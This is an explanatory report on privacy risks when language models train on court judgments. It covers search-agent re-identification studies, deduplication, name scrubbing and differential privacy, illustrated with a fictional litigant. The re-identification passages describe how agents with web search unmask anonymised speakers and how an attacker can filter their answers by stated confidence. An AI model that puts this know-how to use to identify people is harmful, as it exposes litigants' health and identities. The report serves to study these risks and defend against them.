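| Summaries, reports and invented news stories | 0.8 | 11 | 7 | 15 |
| The original judgments as well | 29 | 66 | 82 | 57 |

Only the first row bears on training data. Charpentier and Lison warn that the models may have trained on the unmasked judgments, which would inflate the results. Even so, two models that are small by current standards, with 335 million and 12 billion parameters, recovered no direct identifiers exactly without documents.

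The last row amounts to looking up the answer. This is a real risk wherever an unmasked copy of the judgment survives, for example if a court anonymises it years after publishing it.

### Agents with web search

Current models can run their own searches, read the results and search again. In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) tested 15 configurations of such models on 822 interview transcripts. Each transcript was an invented conversation about work and AI, based on web pages about a real person who had answered questions publicly on Reddit. The researchers removed names and other direct identifiers, hid the Reddit posts from the search results, and asked the models to identify the speaker.

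The five best configurations identified 47 to 48 percent of the speakers. Without search, three models that anyone can download, Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 Flash and DeepSeek-V4 Flash, identified 15 to 28 percent. GPT-4.1 Mini, an older and weaker model, identified 2.8 percent without search. A random guess at a name is almost never right, so most of these successes must come from memory.

The search logs help show whether the model recalled a name or found it by searching. In 22 percent of transcripts, Kimi K3 searched for the right name before any result could have supplied it, so the search only confirmed a name the model had already produced. In another 19 percent, the name first appeared in a search result. When Wen and Li ran the model again without search, it still identified the person in 81 percent of the first group but only 25 percent of the second.

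An attacker can also use a model's stated confidence to tell which answers to trust. For the six strongest configurations with search, 18 to 45 percent of all proposed names were right, compared with 89 to 97 percent of those marked as high confidence. By contrast, when older models answered questions about court cases, their confidence was a poor guide to accuracy.

Masking more names did little to stop these attacks. Wen and Li used Presidio to mask names and similar details in 143 transcripts that at least one configuration had identified. At least one model still identified 85 percent of them. Replacing true facts with plausible false ones cut average accuracy from 75 to 34 percent, but a court cannot publish false facts. Telling the models to protect privacy cut average accuracy to 22 percent, but in 37 percent of the cases where a model then withheld the name, it had already found it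 in its searches.

These people are much easier to find than most litigants, because each had publicly introduced themselves and linked to a web page. Wen and Li also searched 1,250 real interviews that Anthropic had released without names, and could verify only 43 identifications, or 3.4 percent. That rate is probably a better guide to how often people with an ordinary online presence can be identified, though judgments often describe dated public events and interviews about work rarely do.

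Li, Wen and Li (2026), in *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification*, tried to protect 53 interviews from the same collection, all of which they knew to be identifiable. After Presidio removed the names, search agents still identified between 26 and 40 of the speakers, depending on the model. The researchers then had a model find the identifying passages and rewrite them in vaguer terms, which reduced the number to between 0 and 7. Courts would find this harder, because a ruling may depend on the identifying details. Deuber and colleagues point out that a malpractice ruling may depend on whether a doctor is a specialist. In Venn's case, the judge could not explain why Venn lost without mentioning her epilepsy.

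### Whether the Swiss conclusion still holds

Nobody seems to have repeated the Swiss test with current models and live search, but the main reasons for its low result no longer apply. Small models did most of the guessing, GPT-4 declined to guess, and the researchers had to collect the news articles that made identification possible. Agents now collect such articles on their own, so the risk to a litigant whose case reached the news can no longer safely be called "minimal".

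It probably still describes most other litigants. If no public source connects Venn's name with the fall, the lawsuit or her epilepsy, a model can't get her name from memory or by searching. An agent might still name the wrong driver. When agents in the *AgentDoxx* tests failed to identify someone whose name was in their own search results, they usually named another specific person. In Venn's case, that person would be wrongly identified as having epilepsy.

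The number of judgments exposed to such attacks may grow quickly. German states' official websites published only 2.3 percent of court decisions in the decade before the law students' experiment. *Deanonymisation risk of unstructured text* (Evert, 2025) describes a project that aims to anonymise judgments automatically so that courts can publish as many as 1.5 million a year. If people could be identified in even one percent of those, 15,000 judgments a year would be exposed. Evert says the risk of identification from combined details is hard to quantify and calls controlled experiments on it "almost impossible". Even the best anonymisation tools tested for *RAT-Bench* (2026) were far from perfect when such details could identify someone.

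## Removing duplicates and personal details before training

American and Canadian courts usually publish judgments with the litigants' names, so a developer who wants to protect these people has to clean the text before training. The two main methods are deduplication, which removes repeated text, and scrubbing, which removes personal identifiers such as names. Deduplication is more common, partly because it also reduces the compute needed for training. Neither method fully protects litigants when the text comes from court records.

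### How software finds repeated text

*Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (Lee, Ippolito and colleagues, 2021) introduces two tools for finding repeated text. The first finds passages of at least 50 tokens that appear word for word in more than one document.

1. The software joins the whole corpus into one long string.
2. It lists the text that runs from each position to the end of the string, and sorts this list alphabetically. The sorted list is a suffix array.
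3. Identical passages now sit next to each other, so the software reads down the list once and marks neighbours that begin with the same 50 tokens.
4. It deletes the passage from one of the documents.

Comparing every pair of documents in a large corpus would take far too long. Repeated text can instead be found by alphabetically sorting the text's suffixes, the strings that run from each word to the end. For the phrase "fell at work and fell at home", sorting puts "fell at home" directly before "fell at work and fell at home", which exposes the repeated "fell at".

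The second tool uses a technique called MinHash to find whole documents that are nearly the same, such as a news story that two websites published under different headlines.

1. The software breaks each document into all its sequences of five tokens. The similarity of two documents is the number of sequences they share, divided by the number that appear in either.
2. It turns each document into a fingerprint of 9,000 numbers. The chance that two documents agree on any one number equals their similarity.
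3. It splits the fingerprint into 450 groups of 20 numbers, and treats two documents as a possible match if they agree on at least one whole group.
4. It confirms the match by counting the edits needed to turn one document into the other.

If s is the similarity of two documents, then:

chance of a possible match = 1 − (1 − s²⁰)⁴⁵⁰

The software has a 99.5 percent chance of catching a pair of documents with a similarity of 0.8, a 30 percent chance at 0.7 and a 0.04 percent chance at 0.5. It will therefore almost always match a judgment with its reprint, but almost never match a trial judgment with the appeal judgment in the same case.

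### What deduplication achieves

Language models output repeated text far more often than its share of the training data would suggest. Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022), in *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models*, had several models generate text without a prompt. A passage that appeared ten times in the training data came up about 1,000 times as often as one that appeared once. If the same cubic relationship holds for smaller numbers of copies, a judgment that a web crawl finds on four sites (the court's own, CourtListener, Justia and FindLaw) would be 64 times as likely to come up as one it finds on a single site.

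Lee and colleagues trained one model with 1.5 billion parameters on C4, a large collection of web pages, and another on C4 after removing repeated passages. Three research teams then compared the two models.

| What the researchers measured | Trained on the original text | Trained on deduplicated text |
|---|---|---|
| Share of unprompted output copied from the training data (Lee and colleagues) | 1.9 percent | 0.14 percent |
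| Different 400-character passages copied in a million samples (Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel) | 1,427,212 | 68,090 |
| Share of sequences memorised, among those repeated fewer than 35 times (Carlini and colleagues) | 3.6 percent | 1.2 percent |

The model trained on deduplicated text predicted new text at least as well as the one trained without deduplication, so the protection did not reduce quality. All three results come from the same pair of models, so they are not fully independent, and both models are small by current standards.

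Carlini and colleagues also found that deduplication did not help with text that had appeared more than about 100 times in the original corpus. They suspect that the software missed some near-copies. This limit matters most for people in well-known cases, whose stories many websites retell.

Deduplication cannot protect text that appears only once. Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel found that models very rarely generate such text unprompted, and that attackers who obtain it will struggle to tell that it was copied. The best detection method, set to raise a false alarm on one new passage in 1,000, identified only 10 percent of the single-copy passages the model had reproduced. About one generated passage in 1,000 was a copy, so an attacker would get about ten false alarms for each single-copy passage found. These tests used no prompt, however, and an attacker who can write a heading in the style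 of a judgment has a better chance of extracting such text. Lee and colleagues say that deduplication is not enough for private data such as medical records, which they think should never be in training data.

### Near-copies

Models also learn from near-duplicates. Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026), in *The mosaic memory of large language models*, added invented 100-token passages and altered copies of each to the training data of four small models. They used membership inference to measure how well the models had memorised the originals, then calculated how many exact copies would have had the same effect as the altered ones.

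A copy with 10 of its 100 tokens replaced added 60 to 65% as much to memorisation as an exact copy. A copy with half its tokens replaced still added 13 to 19% as much. Paraphrases written by other language models added 13 to 34% as much, and those that shared more words with the original added more. The models seemed to memorise wording much more than meaning, though Shilov and colleagues caution that larger models may behave differently.

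They then looked for near-copies in SlimPajama, a corpus of 627 billion tokens whose makers had already removed near-identical documents. Passages that appeared 1,000 times word for word also had, on average, about 4,000 near-copies within 14 edits. If the makers had also removed every repeated run of 50 tokens, about 2,500 near-copies within 20 edits would still have survived for each passage. In an earlier paper, *Mosaic Memory* (2024), the same researchers found that almost 30 percent of the repeated passages in The Pile, which includes millions of court opinions, also had a near-copy with at most four tokens changed.

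Some near-copies come from templates, such as Wikipedia articles about French communes that differ only in the name and a few facts. Benefit decisions similarly repeat the same paragraphs about the law in thousands of cases. The claimant's illness changes from case to case, so these near-copies probably help a model memorise the template much more than the illness.

### One diagnosis in five documents

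Court records pose a different problem because several documents can state the same fact in different words. For example, five documents in a corpus might mention the epilepsy of Orla Venn, the fictional bus driver.

| Document | What it says about Venn | Longest run of words shared with the trial judge's sentence | After deduplication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial judgment | "Ms Venn has had epilepsy since 2014 and takes valproate for it." | | Kept |
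| The same judgment on another website | The same sentence | 12 | Removed |
| Appeal judgment | "The appellant, Orla Venn, was diagnosed with epilepsy in 2014 and is treated with valproate." | 2 | Kept |
| Docket entry | "Neurologist's letter regarding plaintiff Venn's epilepsy" | 1 | Kept |
| Judgment in a later case | Quotes the trial judge's sentence exactly | 12 | Kept |

The software removes only the reprint. The appeal judgment shares no five-word sequence with the trial judge's sentence, so their similarity is zero. The quotation in the later case is exact, but its 12 words are well under the 50 tokens needed for a match. The docket entry is also too short to match. Lee and colleagues had the same problem with a collection of news sentences, in which 90 percent of the documents had fewer than 50 tokens, so the exact-match tool could not consider them.

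The corpus still contains Venn's diagnosis four times. The appeal judgment probably does little to help a model recite the trial judge's sentence, because it repeats 5 of the 12 words. That is about the same proportion as in the weakest paraphrases in the Shilov experiment, which counted for 0.13 of a copy.

A model can leak the diagnosis without reciting the sentence, though. In the *Hubble* experiment with reworded biographies, the researchers gave models with 8 billion parameters every detail in a biography except one and had them pick the missing one from a list. A model trained on exact copies was right every time, and a model trained on the reworded versions was right 89 percent of the time, compared with about 10 percent for guessing. The biographies covered details such as birthplace and university, not illness, and the test assumed an attacker who knew far more about the person than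 a stranger would know about Venn.

All the measurements of deduplication above count copied text. *Exploring The Empirical Privacy Landscape of Synthetic Data* (2026) cites evidence that how much text a model memorises verbatim does not necessarily predict whether someone can get the same information by asking it questions. The twentyfold reduction may therefore overstate how much deduplication would protect Venn from an employer who asks the model about her health.

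Dataset makers could do better with court records than with web pages, because decisions carry case numbers and an appeal judgment identifies the decision under appeal. Software could use these details to group the documents from one case. Removing Venn's name from every document in the group would be better than deleting all but one, since the appeal judgment may reverse the trial judgment and a lawyer needs both. It would still miss the quotation in the later case.

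Deduplication can also damage legal text. Judges often quote the same legal test word for word, sometimes in passages of more than 50 tokens, so a tool that deletes repeated passages would leave gaps in their judgments. Lee and colleagues worry that deleting repeated text may remove the attribution and leave the content behind.

### How scrubbing works

Scrubbing software finds personal details in two ways. The simpler is to search for patterns, such as the fixed arrangement of digits and hyphens in a Social Security number. *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models* (2026) describes such filters for email addresses and phone numbers. Developers used an early version on the training data for BLOOM, a family of open models.

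Names have no fixed pattern, so the software needs a model trained to recognise them. People first label the names, places and dates in a set of sample documents. The model then learns to predict each word's label from the word and those around it. A capitalised word after "Ms", for example, is probably a surname. The software blanks out or replaces every word whose label is on the developer's list, which normally doesn't include illnesses.

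Personal details are harder for taggers to find in court judgments than in medical records. Pilán, Lison and colleagues (2022) note in *The Text Anonymization Benchmark (TAB)* that medical records tend to contain a fairly narrow set of identifiers, while judgments contain people's life stories. They had people read 1,268 judgments of the European Court of Human Rights and mark every detail that had to be removed to hide a particular person's identity. The benchmark separates direct identifiers, such as a full name, from details that identify someone only in combination, such as nationality and employer.

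The scoring is stricter than usual, since most scoring counts each mention separately. Here, a name counts as hidden only if the software masks every mention of it in the judgment, because one missed mention reveals it. The tests covered a general name tagger, a tagger built for privacy, and models trained further on these judgments.

Pilán and colleagues concluded that the usual taggers cannot be relied on to hide a person's identity. Taggers miss anything outside their categories, such as someone's appearance, job or political opinions. They also remove too much, because many of the dates and places they delete could stay without noticeably raising the risk of identification. The dates that a medical scrubbing tool flagged in nearly all agency decisions are probably an example of this excess removal.

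*RAT-Bench* criticises benchmarks built on real documents, including this one, because privacy concerns limit which identifiers their makers can include. It argues that tests should measure how easily someone could still identify the person after scrubbing.

### What a small miss rate leaves behind

Tagging software missed 7 to 23 percent of identifiers in the tests that Lukas and colleagues cite. The table shows what would remain at these rates in a million judgments with one litigant each, assuming that the software misses each mention independently.

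| Share of mentions missed | Judgments with the name still in them, if each gives it once | If each gives it 10 times | If each gives it 30 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 percent | 230,000 | 927,000 | almost all |
| 7 percent | 70,000 | 516,000 | 887,000 |
| 5 percent | 50,000 | 401,000 | 785,000 |
| 1 percent | 10,000 | 96,000 | 260,000 |

If a tagger misses 5 percent of name mentions, and each miss is independent, then among judgments that mention their litigant 10 times, about four in ten will still contain the name. In practice, misses are not independent. A tagger is likely to miss an unusual surname, or one that is also an ordinary word, repeatedly in the same document, and to catch a familiar one every time. The software can also make a second pass and delete every other appearance of any name it found once. The number of exposed litigants would then depend on how many names the tagger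 never recognises. If it never recognised 5 percent of the names, 50,000 out of a million litigants would be exposed.

Partial scrubbing still reduces the risk for the others. If a judgment names Venn 30 times and the software misses 5 percent of the mentions, an average of 1.5 will remain. In the experiments on court judgments, names leaked roughly in proportion to how often they appeared, so a model would be about 20 times less likely to produce her name. In the same experiments, a model trained on scrubbed judgments still memorised much of the remaining text.

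Some developers replace names with invented ones instead of blanks. *Exploring The Empirical Privacy Landscape of Synthetic Data* describes this as a way to keep the text's structure and usefulness. The invented names could also make the remaining real names harder to exploit. If the software replaces 95 percent of the names, a name that an attacker sees next to a diagnosis has only about a 5 percent chance of being real. But an invented name may belong to a real person. If the software renames Venn "Laura Hughes", a model could associate epilepsy with every Laura Hughes.

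Language models can also scrub personal details, including some that taggers miss. In the interview experiment by Li, Wen and Li, a model that rewrote identifying passages in vaguer terms protected most of the speakers from search agents. The opinions in Pile of Law contain about 10 billion words, or roughly 13 billion tokens. At an illustrative price of 50 cents per million tokens, having a model read them once would cost about $6,500, and rewriting them would cost more. A greater problem than cost is that a rewritten judgment may no longer convey exactly what the judge said.

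### Filters that learn from courts

Removing every name ignores that courts withhold some litigants' names and publish others. *Pile of Law* tested whether a model can learn when courts withhold a name.

The first experiment used decisions of the Board of Immigration Appeals, some of which give only the applicant's initials. The researchers split the decisions into paragraphs, masked the words that referred to the applicant, and trained a small model to predict whether the board had used initials. It reached an F1 score of about 80 percent on paragraphs it had not trained on. F1 combines precision and recall:

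F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

If precision and recall were both 80 percent, the model would find 80 of every 100 paragraphs with initials and wrongly flag 20 that have none.

To check what the model had learned, the researchers then took short biographies with the names and pronouns removed and added a sentence to each, such as one saying that the person was seeking asylum. The model was more likely to recommend initials for people who were seeking asylum or had suffered torture, and less likely for people who had committed a crime. This fits federal regulations, which restrict disclosure about asylum and torture claims but allow some disclosure in criminal proceedings.

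The researchers' separate analysis of the words associated with initials gave less clear results, because it also picked out a good deal of general legal language. They acknowledge that other differences between the cases probably affected it.

In the second experiment, the researchers collected about 500 paragraphs from court opinions that call a litigant "Jane Doe" or "Jane Roe". They made 100 versions of each sentence with ordinary names drawn from census data, then compared the probabilities that different models gave the original and the alternatives. A model trained on Pile of Law favoured "Jane Doe" by about 3 points more than a standard model of similar size. This difference remained after the researchers allowed for the model's slightly stronger tendency to favour "Jane Doe" everywhere, even in biographies that used no pseudonyms.

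Neither experiment tested a working filter. They show that a model can partly predict what judges do, which is much easier than deciding what a training corpus should contain. A filter that learns from American courts will also copy their preference for allowing pseudonyms only in exceptional cases, so it would probably leave Venn's name in place, while a filter that followed German practice would remove it.

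Henderson and colleagues suggest that developers treat the US rules as a minimum and follow those of the country whose values are closest to their own. For health information, the German rules seem better, because the public could still read the original judgment with its names.

### Names, medical facts or whole documents

A developer who wants to stop a model from linking Venn to epilepsy can remove her name from the judgment, remove the mentions of epilepsy, or leave the judgment out of the training data.

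| What the developer removes | What a model could still learn | What a legal model loses |
|---|---|---|
| Litigants' names | A bus driver with epilepsy fell at work and lost her case | The names by which lawyers cite cases |
| Medical facts | Orla Venn fell at work and lost her case | The reason for the ruling, and much of the law on injury and disability |
| Medical exhibits | Whatever the judgment says | Very little, since lawyers don't cite exhibits as precedent |
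| All injury and benefit cases | Little about Venn or anyone like her | Whole areas of law |

A dataset maker could remove party names from the title and text of a judgment but keep them wherever a later judgment cites the case. A model could then learn the citation without learning the litigant's medical history. It would still learn from later judgments that *Venn* is the case about drivers with seizures, which reveals something about the litigant. For most litigants it would learn nothing, because few judgments are cited often.

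Arvin's test with invented case names suggests that models can still reason about law without the real names. But that test changed the questions and not the training data, so a model that had never trained on the names might do worse. A legal assistant with a search tool can look up a case's name when it needs to cite it.

Removing medical facts is harder. The software would have to recognise every illness, drug and symptom, including indirect descriptions such as "she is unable to drive because of seizures". Replacing "epilepsy" with "a medical condition" might be acceptable in a contract dispute that mentions it in passing, but it would make disability decisions nearly useless, because the rules differ from one condition to another.

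Leaving out every benefit and compensation decision would remove 868,000 agency decisions from Pile of Law. A model trained without them would be least helpful to disability claimants, who often can't afford a lawyer. Leaving out only the medical exhibits would make the model much less limited and would still remove the most detailed records. It is probably best to drop those exhibits, remove litigants' names from their own judgments and keep the names in citations. Even then, Venn's colleagues might recognise her, and the tagger would miss some names.

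### Filtering in recent open models

Recent filters for open models are much narrower than this. Common Pile's filter, like the pattern filters for BLOOM's corpus, searches only for details such as email addresses and phone numbers. *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models* measured how often models repeat such details from their training data. Larger models and models with more training repeated more of these details. This suggests that developers will need better filters as models grow.

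No developer appears to have trained the same open model with and without a filter for personal data and reported how much the filter reduced leakage. *Exploring The Empirical Privacy Landscape of Synthetic Data* makes a similar comparison for fine-tuning, measuring both the models' leakage and their capability, but pretraining may give different results.

A university could afford to test scrubbing by training one model on court judgments as published and another on the same judgments with personal details scrubbed. *Hubble* reports that training a model with 1 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens took about 1,130 hours on a single graphics processor, so two such models would take about 2,260 hours. Before scrubbing, the researchers would have to add invented litigants with random diagnoses to both sets of judgments. They could then ask each model about these litigants by name, and test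 both on legal questions to see how much scrubbing had reduced performance.

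## Training with differential privacy

Deduplication and scrubbing only work on text that the software recognises as a copy or as a personal detail. Differential privacy limits the influence of every record on the model, so it covers a sentence about epilepsy as well as a phone number, without having to recognise either. However, the limit applies to each record separately, so it is weaker for a litigant who appears in many court records.

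### The definition

Differentially private training is partly random, so the same corpus can produce different models on different runs. The standard definition, which Ponomareva, Xu and colleagues (2025) set out in *How to DP-fy Your Data*, compares two corpora, D and D′, that are identical except for one record. Training has (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for every such pair and every set S of possible models:

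Pr(training on D gives a model in S) ≤ e^ε × Pr(training on D′ gives a model in S) + δ

For Orla Venn, the fictional bus driver with epilepsy, S could be all the models that answer "epilepsy" when asked about her health. Suppose training without the sentence the judge wrote about her has a 1 in 1,000 chance of producing such a model, by lucky guessing. If epsilon is 2, e^ε is about 7.4, so training with the sentence has at most a 7.4 in 1,000 chance, plus delta. Delta is a small allowance for cases in which the limit fails, and developers usually set it below one divided by the number of records.

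The definition also limits how confident an attacker can justifiably become that a particular record was in the corpus. If an employer starts with even odds that it was, then, ignoring delta, no test of the model can justify odds above 7.4 to 1, a probability of 88 percent. This holds even if the employer has every other record in the corpus and unlimited computing power. Asking the model more questions doesn't weaken the guarantee, and neither does later fine-tuning on other text.

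Ponomareva and colleagues regard an epsilon below 10 as reasonable and one below 1 as strong. The factor e^ε is 2.7 at an epsilon of 1 and about 22,000 at 10. A developer who chooses an epsilon near 10 therefore relies mostly on evidence that real leakage is much smaller than the limit allows.

### How the training works

The usual method changes ordinary training in a few places.

1. The software draws a random batch of records.
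2. For each record separately, it computes the gradient, a list of the small parameter changes that would make the model predict that record better. Ordinary training needs only the total for the batch.
3. It clips each gradient. If the gradient's length is greater than a set limit C, the software shrinks it to length C.
4. It adds up the clipped gradients, adds random noise to the total for every parameter, divides by the batch size and adjusts the parameters.
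5. It adds the privacy cost of this step to a running total.

In symbols, with g for a record's gradient, B for the batch size and σ for the noise multiplier:

clipped g = g ÷ max(1, length of g ÷ C)

adjustment = (sum of clipped gradients + noise with standard deviation σ × C) ÷ B

An unexpected word such as "epilepsy" tends to produce a long gradient, so clipping affects Venn's sentence more than a routine one. The noise then hides most of what remains. Google trained VaultGemma, a model with about 1 billion parameters, this way with a noise multiplier of 0.61. At that setting, the noise in each step is about 19,000 times as long as the largest gradient that any one record can contribute. The model still learns patterns that many thousands of records share, such as grammar, because their gradients point the same way and add up.

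The running total can be lower than the sum of the epsilons for each step. If 100 steps each have an epsilon of 0.1, adding them gives 10. The advanced composition theorem gives about 6.3, with an extra one-in-a-million chance of failure, and current software calculates the total more tightly still. Random sampling lowers the total further because an attacker doesn't know which steps used a given record. VaultGemma's batches averaged about 518,000 records from a corpus of 13 trillion tokens, so each record had roughly a 1 in 25,000 chance of being in any one step.

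Training with differential privacy takes a lot of computation. Clipping each example's gradient separately is the slowest part, and the batches have to be very large to limit the effect of the added noise. In a Google blog post titled *VaultGemma*, Sinha and McKenna (2025) advise developers to train a much smaller model with a much larger batch than they would otherwise choose.

### What counts as one record

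The guarantee depends on what the developer treats as one record, also called the privacy unit.

| Privacy unit | What the guarantee covers in Venn's case |
|---|---|
| A sequence of tokens | The stretch of the trial judgment that mentions her epilepsy |
| A document | The whole trial judgment, but not the appeal judgment |
| A contributor | Everything the trial judge wrote, but not what the appeal judges wrote |
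| The person described | Every text that mentions her |

Only the last unit matches what Venn needs. Contributor-level protection, often called user-level, works well for data like search histories, where people's secrets are mostly in their own data, but Venn wrote none of the text that describes her illness. Brown and colleagues make the same objection about language data in general, because private information spreads across text by many people and some of it concerns people who contributed nothing.

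They also dispute the assumption that widely shared information is less sensitive. Differential privacy lets a model learn what many records have in common. That is sensible for grammar or the law of negligence, but much less so for a diagnosis that an appeal court, a legal database and a newspaper have all repeated.

### A litigant in ten sequences

If the unit is a sequence and k sequences contain the same fact, their epsilons add up and the limit on the odds becomes e^(k × ε). The table assumes an epsilon of 2 and an attacker who starts with even odds that the corpus contained these sequences.

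| Sequences that mention Venn's epilepsy | Total epsilon | Largest change in the odds | Highest certainty the attacker can reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 7.4 times | 88 percent |
| 2 | 4 | 55 times | 98 percent |
| 4 | 8 | about 3,000 times | 99.97 percent |
| 10 | 20 | about 485 million times | almost 100 percent |

With ten sequences, the guarantee rules out almost nothing. Delta also grows, by a factor of (e^(k × ε) − 1) ÷ (e^ε − 1) for k sequences. VaultGemma's delta is about 1 in 9 billion for one sequence but 0.8 percent for ten. For thirteen, it exceeds 100 percent, so the definition permits any leak.

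If a case attracted attention, the litigant's health information could realistically appear in ten training sequences. A judgment of 8,000 words fills about ten sequences of 1,024 tokens, and a disability decision may discuss the claimant's illness in all of them. Venn's trial judge mentioned her epilepsy once, so her count depends on how often reprints, the appeal, later cases and news stories repeat it. Sequences that give only her name don't add to the risk that a model learns her diagnosis.

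A developer could restore the original limit for ten sequences by setting epsilon to 0.2 per sequence. This would require more noise to protect every sequence in the corpus, including the many that contain nothing private.

A weak limit doesn't mean the model will leak. The calculation assumes an attacker who knows the rest of the corpus and can inspect every intermediate version of the model, while an employer using a chatbot sees only its answers. It also assumes that all ten sequences push the parameters in the same direction, which differently worded texts rarely do. Brown and colleagues cite several estimates that real leakage is below the limits the formulas give.

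A model trained with differential privacy can memorise much less than the formal guarantee permits. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-2 on invented facts, such as the capital of a fictional place, and repeated some of them 60 times in each of 15 passes through the data. At an epsilon of 13 or less, the model learned none of them. If each copy counts as a separate record, an epsilon of 6 and 60 copies give a total of 360, and e^360 has 157 digits, so the formula permitted complete memorisation. But the experiment tested only five facts at each level of repetition, and a measurement like this doesn't guarantee the same result for a stronger attack or a different model.

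### Grouping records by person

The direct solution is to treat everything about one person as a single record. *Mind the Privacy Unit! User-Level Differential Privacy for Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2024) notes that this gives everyone the same guarantee, whereas people with more records would otherwise get weaker protection. For Venn, the limit would stay at 7.4 whether the corpus mentioned her once or ten times.

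Texts are easy to group by person when each belongs to only one. In *It's My Data Too*, Ganesh, McKenna and colleagues (2025) studied texts that involve several people, such as an e-mail that reveals the recipient's health by wishing them a good recovery from surgery. They attributed each e-mail to everyone who sent or received it, then trained on a selection in which nobody appeared more than a set number of times.

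Nobody knows an efficient exact method for finding the largest such selection. A simple procedure that goes through the texts and keeps each one unless it would put somebody over the cap did about as well as the alternatives in most of the tests. It tends to keep texts that involve few people, so in a court corpus it would probably drop class actions and cases about accidents with many victims.

The guarantee also protects only what the texts say and treats the list of who appears in which text as fixed, so a model could still reveal a person's connection to a case. This gap matters more for court records than for e-mail, although for published judgments the connection is usually public already.

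A bigger problem is deciding whom a text is about. Dockets list the parties, which makes this easier for court records than for ordinary web pages. But judges and lawyers appear in thousands of cases, so a cap that included them would exclude most of the corpus. A developer would have to count only litigants, patients and perhaps witnesses. The software would then need to recognise that "the appellant" in one judgment is "Ms Venn" in another, and that two litigants called John Smith are different people. This is harder with news stories, which often give no case number.

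Ponomareva and colleagues say that data with a perfect label for every real person is essentially never available. The guarantee weakens gradually when labels are wrong. If the software files one of Venn's records under someone else, her total epsilon rises from 2 to 4 and the limit on the odds rises from 7.4 to 55. The guarantee becomes nearly meaningless only after several such mistakes.

### VaultGemma

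VaultGemma, which Google released in September 2025, is the largest open model trained from the start with differential privacy, according to its technical report, *VaultGemma* (2025), by Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues. It has an epsilon of at most 2 and a privacy unit of 1,024 tokens. Google trained it on the same corpus as its Gemma 2 models, after the usual filters for personal information.

Google's sampling method could include the same document up to seven times, though for most sources it was fewer than three. The guarantee treats each repeat as a separate record. At worst, a judgment that appears once on the web could count as seven records, with a total epsilon of 14 and a limit of about 1.2 million. According to Sinha and McKenna, VaultGemma has essentially not learned a fact that appears in only one sequence, but it can generally supply a fact that appears in many.

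To test for memorisation, Google took about a million passages from the training corpus, gave the model 50 tokens of each and checked whether it produced the next 50. It found no exact or near-exact matches for this model, but found some for every other Gemma model it tested.

Diwan, Wang and Alabi questioned this result in *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*. They argue that a random sample consists mostly of passages that appear once, which models almost never memorise anyway. They instead used 14,460 passages that appear at least five times in The Pile.

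| Model | Parameters | Passages completed exactly (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| VaultGemma | 1 billion | 7.6 |
| Llama 3.2 | 1 billion | 10.7 |
| Gemma 2 | 2 billion | 10.9 |
| Gemma | 7 billion | 13.6 |

Differential privacy reduced memorisation of repeated text by only about 30 percent, so it gives limited protection to people whose cases many websites have copied. With five tries per passage, VaultGemma's measured memorisation rate rose to 9.8 percent. These results are consistent with Google's guarantee, which becomes very weak for text with many copies.

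The test did not include similar passages from outside the training data, a comparison that Cooper and colleagues recommend, so some completions may be good predictions rather than memorized text. Others can't be, such as when VaultGemma was given the first half of a long random-looking code and correctly produced the second half. Diwan and colleagues also asked the model for the contact details of people with common first names. In 2 of 200 answers, they could match the details to a real person, but they couldn't tell whether the details came from the training data.

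The privacy came at a considerable cost in ability. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on three standard tests.

| Test | VaultGemma | Gemma 3, same size, ordinary training | GPT-2, 1.5 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy school science questions (ARC-E) | 52 | 71 | 51 |
| Choosing a sensible ending (HellaSwag) | 39 | 61 | 48 |
| Recalling trivia (TriviaQA) | 11 | 40 | 6 |

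The loss was largest on trivia, which requires a model to recall facts. The mechanism that keeps Venn's epilepsy out of a model also keeps out rare facts that users might want.

A private model may also generate false statements where it lacks information. Ramesh and colleagues had models write encyclopedia articles and measured what share of their claims the real Wikipedia articles supported. On science topics, the share was 39.5 percent for VaultGemma and 50.4 percent for Gemma 3. VaultGemma did no better than GPT-2, which almost certainly hadn't been trained on those articles because they were written after its release. In separate tests on fine-tuned models, they found that differential privacy spread the probability over more possible next words, which makes the model more likely to choose a wrong one. They didn't try training the models to answer "I don't know" when they lack the information.

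A private model could therefore reveal fewer litigants' true diagnoses but attribute false ones to more people.

No larger language model with fully private pretraining appears to have followed VaultGemma in 2026. *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice* (Sinha, 2026), a talk given that June, still used VaultGemma as the evidence that the method works at production scale. The talk was mainly about fine-tuning ordinary Gemma models with differential privacy on a company's own data.

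### The dispute over "public" pretraining data

Most developers who use differential privacy apply it only when fine-tuning on sensitive data. They start with a model that someone else trained normally on web text, which they treat as public. *Advancing Differential Privacy* (2023) reports that several language models lost only a little quality this way. Image models can gain a lot from pretraining on web data. The best private model trained only on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, classified 39 percent of images correctly at an epsilon of 8. Pretraining on 4 billion web images raised this to 87 percent at an epsilon of 1.

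Tramèr, Kamath and Carlini (2022), in *Position*, object to calling such models private. They imagine a company that fine-tunes GPT-2 on customers' messages with an epsilon of 0.1 and promises that the model preserves privacy. When a customer named Peter W. types his own name, the model gives his phone number and address. The company's claim is technically correct, because GPT-2 had learned these details from the web, not from his messages. The company is hypothetical, but GPT-2 really had memorised the details of a man the researchers call Peter W.

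Tramèr and colleagues argue that explaining the guarantee better is not enough, because people already find differential privacy hard to understand and dividing their data into protected and unprotected parts makes it harder. If such a model leaks, people may also stop trusting differential privacy where organisations apply it to all the data, as in a census.

Training a model on court records can harm a litigant even if the records were already public, because the model can remove the practical obscurity that once protected that person. Tramèr and colleagues compare the model to someone who gathers a person's scattered details and posts them where anyone can find them, which does harm even if each detail was already public. This is a reason to doubt the argument that the harm came from publishing the information, not from training on it.

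They also doubted that web pretraining would help with truly sensitive data, since researchers were mostly testing on "private" data that closely resembled the web. A later study of image models weakened this objection somewhat by getting good results on chest X-rays, although, as they point out in an updated version of their paper, it did not include a model trained privately from scratch for comparison. They also object that large models usually run on someone else's servers, so a law firm that used one would have to send its clients' files to another company.

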